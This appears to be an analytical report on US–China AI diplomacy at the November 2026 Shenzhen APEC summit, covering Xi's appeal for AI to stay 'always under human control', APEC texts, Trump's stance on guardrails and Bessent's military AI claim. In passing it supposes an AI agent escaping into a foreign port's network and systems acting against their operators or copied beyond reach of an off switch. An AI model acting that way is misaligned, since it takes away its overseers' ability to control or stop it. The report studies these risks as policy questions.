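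As far as anyone had said publicly, the incident channel was not yet working either. Reports of Bessent's speech differ slightly on its progress. Reuters reported him as saying that the two sides had agreed to establish it, while Newsroom America listed it among the things they expected to do. Sputnik wrote in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the two countries "are establishing" it.

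Bessent made the channel's purpose somewhat clearer. According to Newsroom America's summary, either country would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models". If an American company's agent escaped into a Chinese port's network, it would be up to Washington to alert Beijing. Bessent's speech revived the idea of a warning but not a duty to send one, and he did not define "serious". EconoTimes noted that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

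### What people expected of Shenzhen on AI

Bessent had raised expectations by linking the summit to the Dialogue. Other American officials lowered them by telling CNBC that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). Trump said he wanted to discuss nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine. The Associated Press reported that questions about how to handle AI also remained open before the meeting, but neither government had publicly promised a new agreement on the subject.

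The most specific suggestion came from a risk analyst outside government, who saw room for an AI security hotline, Stan reported. The two governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, so the presidents could have created a hotline by settling the details that the September texts left open and setting a date for it to start working.

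## Xi's speeches to the APEC meetings, 18 and 19 November 2026

Xi gave two speeches in Shenzhen before his talks with Trump, one to business leaders on 18 November and one to the APEC leaders the next morning. In both speeches he presented AI as a source of economic growth and did not mention human control of AI or AI safety.

### The speech to the CEO Summit

The APEC CEO Summit is a business conference that runs alongside the leaders' meeting. Xi spoke there on the morning of 18 November, hours before he greeted Trump at the airport. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026) is mostly about open trade and China's attractions as a market. It mentions AI in two sentences, both in a passage on innovation.

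In one sentence he said that "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) and large AI models had "emerged in large numbers". He credited APEC's members, which include the United States, as a group and did not single out Chinese companies or models. In the other he called for partnerships in science and technology and deeper cooperation in "the digital economy and AI". He did not say what form the cooperation should take.

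Later in the speech, Xi praised Chinese technology without using the term AI. He called China a "super-sized innovation testing ground", where companies try out new technologies in real conditions and improve them. His examples were factory and farm robots, self-driving vehicles and delivery drones. Xinhua's Chinese text is more playful and describes robot dogs going down to the countryside to farm. Xi did not mention human supervision here, though these machines can injure people. He presented testing as a way to turn inventions into growth, whereas Bessent, eight days earlier, had talked about checking powerful models before launch.

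Readers could mistake two phrases in the speech for statements about AI safety. Xi said there could be "no prosperity without security", but he meant peace in the region. He also asked for a "people-centered" philosophy, an expression he had applied to AI at the White House in September, but in Shenzhen he was talking about economic development and how widely people share in it.

The only new organisation he backed was a World Association for Bay Areas Economic Cooperation, meant for coastal regions such as the one around Shenzhen. The business leaders issued their own document that day, the "Shenzhen initiative", the first of its kind in the summit's 30 years. According to People's Daily Online's *APEC CEO Summit 2026 releases Shenzhen initiative* (2026), it includes a call for inclusive growth through technological innovation.

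### The remarks to the APEC leaders

Xi chaired the leaders' meeting on 19 November and met Trump that afternoon. His opening remarks to the leaders were online in Chinese by 10:25 that morning. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) proposed building an Asia-Pacific community on four "pillars" of trade, connectivity, innovation and development. He put AI under innovation and counted AI and the digital economy among "the engines of innovation-driven growth".

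Xi wanted the region to build more digital infrastructure, improve data governance, and let data cross borders efficiently and securely. He also asked for an "open ecosystem for innovation" and for "the broad application of AI" to modernise industry. Data governance was the closest he came to regulating AI. Rules on where data may travel can affect what developers train models on, but they do not help anyone supervise or stop a finished system.

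The Chinese texts do not mention AI safety either. In the leaders' remarks, Xi uses *anquan*, which means both safety and security, for data flows and for energy and food supplies. In the CEO Summit speech, he uses it only for food. Neither text contains *guankong*, the word for control in China's account of the September talks.

Some of Xi's remarks were probably aimed at Washington. He called for regional cooperation to be "open and integrated, rather than exclusive or fragmented", and for a "nondiscriminatory environment" for work on science and technology. He named no country, and his wording was milder than Mao's complaint three days earlier about "exclusive small circles" in AI, but four APEC economies had just joined the American-led supply-chain group.

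He ended with China's contributions. Xinhua's *Xi announces measures to consistently support Asia-Pacific cooperation* (2026) lists 20 million US dollars for APEC projects and a research centre in Shenzhen to study the Asia-Pacific community. China will also set up "cooperation institutions" for digital technology, cross-border data, clean energy and smaller businesses. The one for digital technology may well end up working on AI, though Xi did not say so. He offered no shared computing power, open models or AI training courses. The money is for every subject APEC deals with and comes to less than a million dollars per member economy, so it would not pay for much computing.

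Chinese state media also treated the remarks as being about growth. Li and Sun (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* that Xi had addressed how to keep cooperation going, preserve openness and find new sources of growth.

### The message to the region and the message to Washington

Xi had raised AI safety at APEC a year earlier, so the forum's focus on trade and growth probably does not explain his silence on it in 2026. When South Korea hosted the leaders in 2025, he told them that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair", according to the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also called for cooperation on open-source technologies, promoted China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to help APEC members improve AI literacy. Neither of his 2026 speeches included any of this,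 even though he was the host and had more say over the agenda.

| Date | Audience | Xi's main points on AI | Safety or human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | APEC leaders in South Korea | Orderly development, open-source cooperation, AI literacy, a new international organisation | AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump at the White House | Continued dialogue, joint prevention of misuse | AI "always under human control" |
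| 18 November 2026 | Business leaders in Shenzhen | Large AI models as a regional achievement, closer cooperation | Not mentioned |
| 19 November 2026, morning | APEC leaders in Shenzhen | AI as an engine of growth, broad application | Not mentioned |
| 19 November 2026, afternoon | Trump in Shenzhen | More communication and coordination | Prevention of security risks, AI "always under human control" |

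Xi had made the human-control appeal in public on 24 September, before Shenzhen, but he did not repeat it in either of his APEC speeches. In Shenzhen, where APEC was meeting, he made it to one of APEC's members. The speeches do not support describing it as a message to the region or as a theme of China's year as host.

The two messages are compatible, since a government can want AI in every factory and also want people to be able to overrule it. But doing both is difficult in practice, because the more decisions a country hands to AI systems, the harder it is for people to supervise them. A small APEC economy that buys an AI agent to run its electricity grid needs engineers who can overrule the agent just as much as China or the United States does. Xi spoke to leaders from such economies about adoption on the morning of 19 November.

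Xi may see keeping AI under human control mainly as a matter for the two countries whose companies build most of the leading systems. That would fit with Guo calling China and the United States "two leading AI powers" in May. It fits less well with Guo's statement in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, since most APEC economies are UN members and would have a say there.

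### What the APEC leaders adopted

China had hoped for more on AI from the summit as a whole. EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026) reported on 14 November that Beijing wanted a "Shenzhen declaration" with practical results in four areas, including AI. On 19 November the leaders adopted the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (APEC, 2026). The change of title may not mean much, as APEC's website has a page headed "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration". APEC works by consensus, so the Outlook records what all members, including the United States, could accept, and cannot be read as China's own position.

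The leaders dealt with technology in three paragraphs under the heading "Innovation". They supported "human-centric innovation, responsible approaches" and the adoption of new technologies in every part of the economy. They also encouraged members to address risks such as data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse, all of which are harms that people cause with technology. They did not mention the danger that human control is meant to prevent, which is a system acting against its operators' wishes.

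Xi had also asked for an "open ecosystem for innovation", but the leaders left out "open" and agreed on one that is "competitive, resilient and secure". They added a sentence on respecting intellectual property when developing new technologies. That probably pleased American officials, who accuse Chinese actors of training models on the outputs of American ones, though it would also suit publishers and artists worried about their work.

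In the English paragraphs on innovation, the term "AI" occurs only in the name of the APEC AI Initiative, a programme for 2026 to 2030 that the leaders adopted in South Korea and now commended. Elsewhere in those paragraphs they wrote of "digital and emerging technologies". The Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) (the same title in Chinese), differs at one point. It warns of the misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", where the English has "digital and emerging technologies". APEC negotiates in English, so the English wording is the safer guide to what the members agreed.

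The vague term "digital and emerging technologies" may have been chosen to avoid an argument between the two delegations over Trump's renaming of AI. APEC's ministers used the ordinary name in July, but Washington and Beijing have used different names since Trump's order in September. This is an inference from the dates and the wording, but it would explain why "AI" appears mainly in names APEC had already adopted. If it is right, the Chinese warning about misuse could be left over from an earlier draft.

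Later in the Outlook, the leaders supported reliable and affordable electricity for developing digital and emerging technologies, and the use of those technologies to improve energy systems. Such use would include an AI agent balancing a grid, and the leaders set no condition about who must be able to overrule it.

### The annexed statement on jobs

The leaders also adopted a separate text on technology and work. Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026) gives the official English title. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026) ("APEC in focus: APEC statement on emerging technologies promoting employment and prosperity in the Asia-Pacific"), again mentions AI only in the title of the 2025 initiative.

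In the statement the leaders promised to expand retraining and vocational courses, strengthen the protection of workers' rights and help smaller companies adopt digital tools. They encouraged public and private job agencies to use the new technologies to match workers with vacancies, and supported wider use of these technologies in farming, energy, schools, transport and hospitals. They mentioned safety only once, saying they wanted technology to make workplaces safer and healthier. They did not discuss whether a person should review an automated decision about who gets a job.

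The statement sets no targets or deadlines and commits no money. APEC's working group on human resources will lead the follow-up with other groups, and senior officials will include progress in a yearly report on economic and technical cooperation. Nobody is assigned to examine how AI systems behave.

### What APEC's ministers and officials did in July

APEC had discussed the security of AI earlier in the year, at meetings China hosted in Chengdu. On 23 July the ministers responsible for digital policy agreed on a joint statement with five themes, including connectivity, economic growth and digital skills (APEC, 2026, *APEC Digital and AI Ministers Issue Joint Statement*). The next day a High-Level Forum on AI brought together ministers, officials, companies and researchers to discuss AI that is "secure, responsible and inclusive". Secure development was one of the forum's four priorities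 (APEC, 2026, *APEC High-Level Forum Issued Statement on AI Development in the Asia-Pacific*).

China seems to have wanted a stronger result from Chengdu. According to APEC's *Cooperation in Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chinese officials told their APEC colleagues in May to expect an "Action Initiative on AI Development" from the forum, which China's internet regulator was to host. The participants instead issued a "statement" in which they promised to hold policy dialogues on AI in APEC's digital economy group, covering innovation, adoption, access and "other emerging issues". Human control could come up under the last heading.

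Little of this reached the leaders' texts in November. The leaders noted the ministers' meeting and the "Digital Week" events around it but did not repeat the forum's priority on secure AI. They also agreed on less than in their 2025 declaration, where they called for more "security, accessibility, trustworthiness, and reliability" in AI, as quoted in the Manila Bulletin report *APEC Leaders Launch AI for All Initiative*, carried by Magzter.

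## The Chinese statement of 19 November on keeping AI under human control

Xi's appeal to Trump on the afternoon of 19 November is one sentence in China's readout of their talks. In the English version from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, Xi asked the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, prevent AI's security risks, and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The APEC leaders adopted nothing on human control of AI.

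### A record of the talks, written in Beijing

News reports that attribute the sentence to a Chinese embassy statement appear to be quoting this readout, because the wording is the same. The Chinese Embassy in Washington does not seem to have issued its own statement, though it may well have reposted the readout. The sentence is therefore Xi's, as officials in Beijing summarised it.

The statement reports what Xi told Trump during the talks. The Chinese text, by Yang and Wang, appeared at 16:13, after the talks had ended. China's internet regulator had posted it on its website without comment by 16:46, and the embassy's English version is timestamped 18:00.

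The English version on People's Daily Online has a conflicting time stamp of 14:04, probably before the talks began. That time must be wrong, because the page includes photographs of the meeting. The photographs' file names contain a time stamp that converts to 20:04 in Beijing, so the editors probably posted the page that evening.

Xi gave no hint of the appeal when he greeted Trump at the airport the day before. According to the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, he looked forward to discussing US–China relations, Asia-Pacific cooperation and "the global landscape".

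The readout summarizes Xi's remarks on AI without quoting them, so "always under human control" may not be his exact wording, although he had used almost the same words in public in September. The sentence may also condense a longer exchange, and the readout does not show how long the presidents discussed AI.

### The last item in Xi's remarks

Xi's remarks fill two paragraphs of the readout. The first is about the relationship as a whole. In the second, he asks both governments to act on what the presidents have agreed, and to make "a longer list of cooperation and a shorter list of problems". He then discusses Taiwan, trade, and joint work against drugs, illegal immigration, and telecom and online fraud. His remarks end with the sentence on AI.

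AI's place at the end does not show that Xi thought it mattered least. The September readout put his remarks on Taiwan last, after AI, and few readers would conclude that he cared less about Taiwan than about AI.

In the neighbouring sentences, Xi describes cooperation on drugs, migrants and fraud as "quite productive" and says the two countries can strengthen it. He claims no such results for AI, although the governments had agreed on the AI Dialogue and the incident channel less than two months earlier. He tells "the U.S. side" what it should do on Taiwan but addresses both countries on AI, so he was not accusing Washington of having lost control of its systems.

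China has placed AI next to law enforcement before. Its statement after Xi met Biden in November 2023 listed AI alongside subjects such as counternarcotics, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank in Washington, noted. Drugs and online fraud cross borders, and two rivals can work on them without settling their larger disputes. Chinese officials may see AI the same way, though the order of a list is weak evidence.

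### The Chinese wording and its translations

Chinese state media and the embassy translated the sentence differently. The table compares the embassy's English with the shorter English report that Xinhua published that evening.

| Chinese | Closest meaning | Embassy | Xinhua's shorter report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fangfan* | take precautions against | "prevent" | "guard against" |
| *anquan fengxian* | safety or security risks | "security risks" | "safety risks" |
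| *shizhong* | from beginning to end | "always" | "always" |
| *chuyu … zhi xia* | be under | "is … under" | "remains under" |
| *renlei kongzhi* | control by humankind | "human control" | "human control" |

The translators also joined the parts of the sentence differently. The Chinese sentence has three phrases separated by commas, with no word for "and" or "in order to" between them. The embassy translated them as three equal requests. Xinhua wrote that the countries should communicate and coordinate "to guard against" the risks and ensure control, which makes the first phrase the means to the other two.

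In the embassy's version, each government could keep its own AI under control without consulting the other, whereas in Xinhua's the two are supposed to do so together. The Chinese text allows both readings, but Xinhua's better fits a remark addressed to another president, who can do little about AI in China except by agreement with Beijing.

The Xinhua version on People's Daily Online, also headed *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, has "security risks" instead of "safety". It also uses the embassy's "new vision" instead of "new positioning", and "major setbacks" over Taiwan instead of "major disruptions". If the photograph files give the right time, Xinhua's editors probably revised their first translation to match the official one. Beijing would then have settled on "security" as the English word.

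### Communication and coordination

Two governments communicate when they tell each other what they are doing, and coordinate when each adjusts its actions to fit the other's. The United States and China could coordinate, for example, by requiring their developers to run the same test before releasing any model that can break into computer networks.

Washington had already accepted communication in September, when it agreed to the Dialogue and the incident channel. The readout mentions neither. Xi separately says that "communication between our teams should also keep pace", but he is referring to the whole relationship. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, whose team held the first round of the Dialogue in New York, attended the Shenzhen talks, but the readout does not give him or anyone else a task on AI.

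Coordination could mean much more than the September agreement, as China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had suggested. On 23 October Wang met John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees, and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas L. Friedman in Xiongan, a new city in northern China. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes Wang as wanting the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards".

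If Xi had that in mind, his request was close to what the White House had ruled out in September, when Kratsios rejected any drift towards global governance. But Wang spoke of discussing rules, which the United States could do without adopting any. Xi may also have meant only that officials should avoid surprising each other. His sentence fits either aim, and Trump could have taken it as the smaller request while Chinese diplomats pursued the larger one.

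He also did not say whose conduct the governments would coordinate. Private companies build most of the leading models in both countries, so coordination between ministries would change little unless each government could make its companies comply.

### Security risks or safety risks

In English, specialists mostly use *safety* for protection against harm that nobody intended and *security* for protection against harm caused by an attacker. If an AI agent that balances a power grid cuts power to a hospital, that is a safety failure if the agent misread a sensor and a security failure if a hacker took it over and ordered the cut.

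A power company would need different precautions for each. It would guard against the misread sensor by testing the agent on unusual conditions before connecting it to the grid and monitoring it afterwards. It would keep the hacker out by protecting the agent's passwords and software, and its government might try to stop criminals from getting models that are good at finding software flaws.

The distinction affects how much two rivals can cooperate. Chinese and American engineers could share a test for misread sensors with little risk, since both countries want their grids to stay on. Security work is harder to share because each government sees the other as a likely attacker. An American official who explained how the grid's defences work could reveal weaknesses to a possible intruder.

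*Anquan* means both safety and security, so Xi did not have to choose between them. The context doesn't settle which he meant. He had just been talking about drugs and fraud, which suggests he was thinking of criminals, but he went straight on to human control, which suggests systems that act against their operators' wishes. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) treats the appeal as being about safety. He most likely meant both, so the word "security" in the official English should not be read as excluding accidents.

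The Chinese verb, *fangfan*, is more modest than the embassy's translation. It is closer to taking precautions against something, as a city does against floods when it builds levees, than to promising to prevent it. Xi was asking for precautions, and a government could take many of them and still suffer a serious incident.

He did not say which precautions he meant. The readout contains no mention of specific types of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, no proposed test or threshold, and nothing about who would judge whether a model was too dangerous to release. Nine days earlier, Bessent had at least named pre-launch checks as something for the two governments to compare.

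### Control at all times

Human control can mean approving each action, supervising with the power to intervene, or having an off switch. Xi did not choose among these, but his word "always" makes even an off switch a demanding requirement. The grid agent's switch would have to work in the middle of the night, after every software update, and after someone had copied the agent to other computers.

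Open-weight models complicate the appeal because their developers cannot recall copies. Chinese companies release many of these models, so a strict reading of human control would restrict China's own industry at least as much as America's. Beijing could reply that whoever runs a copy controls it. By that standard, a model run by a criminal would still be under human control, so only Xi's request to guard against security risks covers that danger.

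The Chinese word for "human" here, *renlei*, usually means humankind, not an individual person. It fits the fear that humanity might lose control of AI at least as well as it fits a rule that an engineer must approve each command. Xi was therefore probably not asking for the strictest arrangement, in which a person approves every command.

"Ensure" may be the hardest word to act on. A government would have to know which powerful systems companies were running, what those systems could do without human approval, and whether anyone could stop them, and it would need the legal power to make a company shut one down. Each government would then have to convince the other that it had done all this, which would take inspections or some other form of access, and Xi proposed none in the published text.

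His sentence applies to AI in general and does not mention weapons or armed forces. The next day, according to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but the Chinese readout mentions no such agreement.

### What changed after September

The November sentence is shorter and more general than the September readout's paragraph on AI. It leaves out the benefits of AI, Xi's complaint about the two countries guarding against each other, and the Dialogue.

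The verb *fangfan* ("guard against") appears in both the November statement and Xinhua's Chinese report of the September talks. In September Xi wanted the two sides to guard "jointly" against people misusing AI, while in November he wanted them to guard against its safety and security risks, which include accidents as well as misuse. The word "jointly" was dropped in November, though "coordination" partly conveys the same idea.

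The word for control also changed, from *guankong* to *kongzhi*. *Kongzhi* lacks the administrative sense of *guankong*, and an engineer would use it for controlling a machine. The new wording therefore shifts the meaning slightly from government regulation towards direct operation by a person. The change is not visible in the English translations, which both use "human control".

The English wording also differs on what should be kept under human control. At the White House ceremony Xi spoke of "the development of AI", and Wang used the same phrase in October, according to Xinhua. In Shenzhen Xi spoke of AI itself. A government can control development by deciding who may train a powerful model, or how fast, but control over AI itself also has to cover what a system does after its release.

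Little can be concluded from these changes. No Chinese official has explained them, and the September readout already referred to controlling the technology, while Xi's public remarks that day referred to controlling its development. The Shenzhen meeting was also shorter than the one in the Oval Office, so the drafters may have had less to summarise.

The missing Dialogue matters more. The November round was still due, but Chinese officials did not use the 19 November readout to announce a date for it or to count the presidents' own conversation as the round, though the readout was an obvious place to do either.

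### What the readout attributes to Trump

In the Chinese account, Trump mentions AI once, when he lists "super intelligence" after farm products and energy as a field for more cooperation. The list comes in a passage about trade, investment and the fight against fentanyl.

In September, according to the Chinese readout, Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. In November, AI was one item in a list that began with farm products and included energy. The United States sells both to China, so Trump may have been thinking of AI as business. The list doesn't specify what he hoped to sell or share. He might have meant chips, which his own government had restricted further three days before, or the Dialogue.

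The Chinese readout records no reply from Trump to Xi's appeal, either accepting human control as a shared aim or objecting to it. Euronews reported that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, but the readout does not include that warning. The lack of a recorded objection to human control therefore does not show that he agreed. Chinese officials chose which of his remarks to include, and they had little reason to publicise a disagreement at a summit they were hosting.

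### The action plan and the missing AI commitment

According to a paragraph near the end of the Chinese readout, the two presidents considered the meeting positive and constructive, and agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to carry out "the consensus between the two presidents". That paragraph does not mention AI.

The plan did not yet exist. The Chinese verb, *zhiding*, means to formulate or draw up, and the readout gives no deadline, author or list of subjects. Xi had explained in talks in September what he wanted the relationship to look like. Xinhua's report lists four aims: cooperation should come first, competition should have limits, differences should be manageable and peace should be within reach. AI could fit under any of them. For instance, the incident channel would help manage differences, and export controls are part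 of the competition.

The action plan might cover AI indirectly. If "the consensus between the two presidents" includes the September outcomes, carrying it out would include the Dialogue and the channel. This reading is reasonable because the Chinese government listed both among the visit's achievements. However, the list also included giant pandas, and the readout does not single out any item for the plan. Describing the plan as an AI agreement therefore goes beyond what the Chinese text records either president as saying.

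After the 2023 summit, the White House reported that Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. Only the US government wrote that statement, but it attributed a shared position to both leaders. China's account of Shenzhen has no equivalent statement about AI. In it, Xi asks for human control and Trump asks for cooperation on super intelligence, but the paragraph on what they agreed includes neither.

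## The American response to Xi's appeal

In the Chinese readout, Trump calls for more cooperation on "super intelligence" but neither accepts nor rejects Xi's appeal for human control. Trump and Bessent gave the rest of the American response to other audiences. On the morning of 19 November, before he met Xi, Trump spoke against regulating AI. After the meeting he said both leaders favoured some guardrails, and on 20 November Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

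### Trump's remarks to the APEC leaders

Trump told the other APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed regulation or "anything to control and stifle SI" and would not allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The story was online by 13:10 Shenzhen time and describes the meeting with Xi as still to come, so Trump cannot have been replying to Xi's remarks that afternoon. He had, however, heard the same appeal in September. Euronews presented the two men's remarks as contrasting positions "at talks in Shenzhen", which makes them look like an exchange.

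Reporters disagreed about whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. Bloomberg used "robust". Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026) ("Donald Trump rejects any globalist regulation of AI") uses "globalist", as does the Turkish news agency headline cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Opposes ‘Globalist Regulation’ of AI at APEC Summit in China* (2026). Opposing robust regulation would rule out strict American laws too, while opposing globalist regulation leaves room for them and for agreements with a single country. "Globalist" is probably right, because Kratsios had used it about AI in September and Trump was talking to foreign leaders. The phrase "anything to control and stifle SI" is broad whichever adjective came before it.

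Trump and Xi also meant different things by "control". Trump objected to governments controlling the AI industry, while Xi wanted people to control AI systems. A government can reject state control of the industry and still want human control of AI if it trusts companies to supervise what they build, which is roughly the Trump administration's approach. Journal du Net expects no federal legal framework for AI during Trump's presidency and describes a preference for self-regulation by the companies. But Xi asked the two governments to "ensure" human control, and a government that leaves supervision to companies has few ways to check whether they are doing it.

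Trump refuses international rules mainly because of the race with China. He has argued several times that such rules could slow the United States down, according to Journal du Net. He made this argument in China a few hours before he met Xi.

### Refusals since September

Trump had taken much the same position for two months. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments there the same day to adopt guardrails. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Bloomberg took Trump's 24 September post about leaving AI alone to mean that he expected no moves on guardrails at the White House summit.

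Trump gave his reasons most fully on 26 September, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said the people asking for brakes wanted to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". He also rejected working with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The White House had published its agreement with China on the AI Dialogue the night before.

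On 29 September, the day he signed the order renaming AI, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He seems to distinguish between governing AI together, which he refuses to do, and discussing its risks, which his officials had just agreed to do.

These reasons depend on the United States being ahead. The country in the lead gives away more than it gets back by sharing its methods, so Trump's refusal makes sense on his own terms. If China caught up, the same reasoning would favour cooperation. His reasons also have little to do with the dangers of AI, which he had dismissed on 26 September by comparing them to global warming and other supposed hoaxes.

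The two presidents are closer on the pace of AI development. Both had rejected calls from people in the American technology industry to slow down, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Xi did not ask for a slowdown in his appeal for human control either.

By early November Trump sounded less hostile to safeguards. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) appeared on 9 November. The next day, Bessent told the gala in New York that the two countries would discuss keeping human judgment in command.

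### "Minimum" and "joint" guardrails

After the Shenzhen talks, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed SI and shared a strong interest in it. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of that minimum.

The exact words are uncertain. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator that converts dollar sums into yen, so its English text was probably translated from Japanese. Its version of Trump's speech that morning has him opposing "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", which looks like Bloomberg's quotation translated into another language and back. The word "minimum" may also have been translated this way.

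The headline also goes further than the quotation. In it, the leaders "agree on" minimum guardrails, while Trump said only that they thought having some would be good. He also said they had not settled on what the guardrails would be.

On 20 November, Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), notes that he gave no details. This may be another version of the NBC remark, since it was already 20 November in Shenzhen when BigGo Finance published its story. "Joint" would be a larger concession than "minimum", because it implies safeguards that the two countries adopt together, and in September Trump had not wanted to govern AI with Xi at all. But he had used "guardrails" loosely all year. In May he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together" on them, and in September he described the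 Justice Department as America's guardrail.

### Bessent's account of a military understanding

Bessent was more specific. In his CNBC interview on 20 November, after returning to Washington, he called an agreement on military AI one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
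- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers far more than the other two. For example, a warship might have an AI system that can fire its defensive guns without human involvement. A low-flying missile may leave the crew only seconds to react. Under the first version, the system could not fire unless a sailor took some part in the decision. Under the other two it could, because shooting down one missile would not count as a major action.

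If the same ship's fleet is about to attack a port, all three versions require a human to be involved, but they differ on what happens next. The third applies only to launching the operation, so an admiral could approve the attack and then let an AI system choose targets for the following week. The first version would certainly forbid that, and the second probably would.

"Involved" is also a weak word, because it could mean that the admiral approves the attack, watches on a screen and can stop it, or is only in the room. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes humans as staying "in the loop", the strictest form of human control. Bessent did not promise that much in any of the remarks quoted from the interview.

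It is safest to attribute only the narrowest version to both presidents, since Bessent twice qualified his broad sentence with "major". Even that version would be new for the two countries if Xi confirmed it, because Biden and Xi's 2024 affirmation covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A major military operation could also be a conventional invasion or blockade.

### What is in writing

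Bessent said that competition had nothing to do with it "when it says that both sides agree", as if he were referring to a document, though he may just have been speaking loosely on live television. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

After the September summit, the White House issued a fact sheet that included the Dialogue and the incident channel, but it does not seem to have issued one for Shenzhen. The closest document is a press release, The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) ("in case you missed it"), which promotes a live Fox News interview that Trump gave from Shenzhen. The release came out in Washington on the afternoon of 19 November but dates the interview to the previous night. Given the time difference, Trump almost certainly gave the interview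 before his talks with Xi, so it cannot describe them.

| | Chinese readout, 19 November | Trump on guardrails, 19 and 20 November | Bessent on CNBC, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose account | Chinese officials, summarising Xi | Trump's own | Bessent's, on behalf of both presidents |
| In writing | Yes | No | No |
| Subject | AI in general | Unspecified guardrails | Military decisions |
| Limited to "major" actions | No | Not specified | Yes, in two of three versions |
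| Presented as | Xi's request | A view both leaders share | An agreement |
| Support from the other government | Trump calls for cooperation on SI but does not mention human control | None in the Chinese readout | None in the Chinese readout |

Beijing does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied Bessent's account. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Chinese ministry does not mention any safety mechanism agreed by the leaders, and neither does Xinhua's shorter report.

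The presidents may have discussed weapons separately, and the Chinese drafters may have left that out. Or Bessent may have been describing Xi's general appeal in military terms. If Xi said that AI must always be under human control and Trump agreed that no machine should start a war, an American official could fairly call that an agreement, and a Chinese official could fairly report only what Xi said.

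Washington's reporting of the September talks gives reason for caution, because American officials had already once turned a polite reaction from Xi into a commitment, on a much less serious matter. On 25 September Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name Super Intelligence, according to Al Jazeera. By that night, the White House had stated in a fact sheet that the leaders agreed to use the name. China's list of outcomes did not include this agreement.

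In Bessent's favour, the understanding he described would require very little of Xi, and he described it within a day of the meeting to an audience that included Chinese officials. If he had made it up, he would have risked a denial a few weeks before the presidents were due to meet again. It is reasonable to believe that the two men discussed the subject and found nothing to argue about, but there is much weaker evidence that they made a commitment with agreed wording.

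### Why Washington can accept one limit and refuse general rules

Trump refused to "control and stifle SI" on the morning of 19 November. That afternoon, according to his Treasury Secretary, he accepted a limit on AI. The two positions conflict less than they seem to.

A general rule, such as requiring every developer to pass an international test before releasing a model, would slow American companies, and Trump thinks it would put their lead over China at risk. A promise to involve a human in launching a major operation applies to presidents and generals rather than companies, so it delays no product and gives China no access to American technology. Bessent made this argument when he said that competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

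The understanding between the two presidents also needs no international body, inspectors or secretariat, and either president can drop it without anyone's permission. It therefore avoids the "globalist" control that Trump and Kratsios object to, meaning outsiders with a say over American technology.

Xi's appeal asks for little that he or Trump would not want anyway, because each would mostly be promising to keep his own power. Few presidents would let a program decide to start a war, and a Chinese leader who also heads the armed forces has at least as much reason to keep that decision for himself.

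Neither country can check whether the other is keeping its promise. American satellites might detect missiles leaving a Chinese launcher, but not whether an officer or a program had given the order. Inspectors would need access to command systems that both armies keep secret. Rules for companies would be more intrusive, but officials could at least examine a model before its release.

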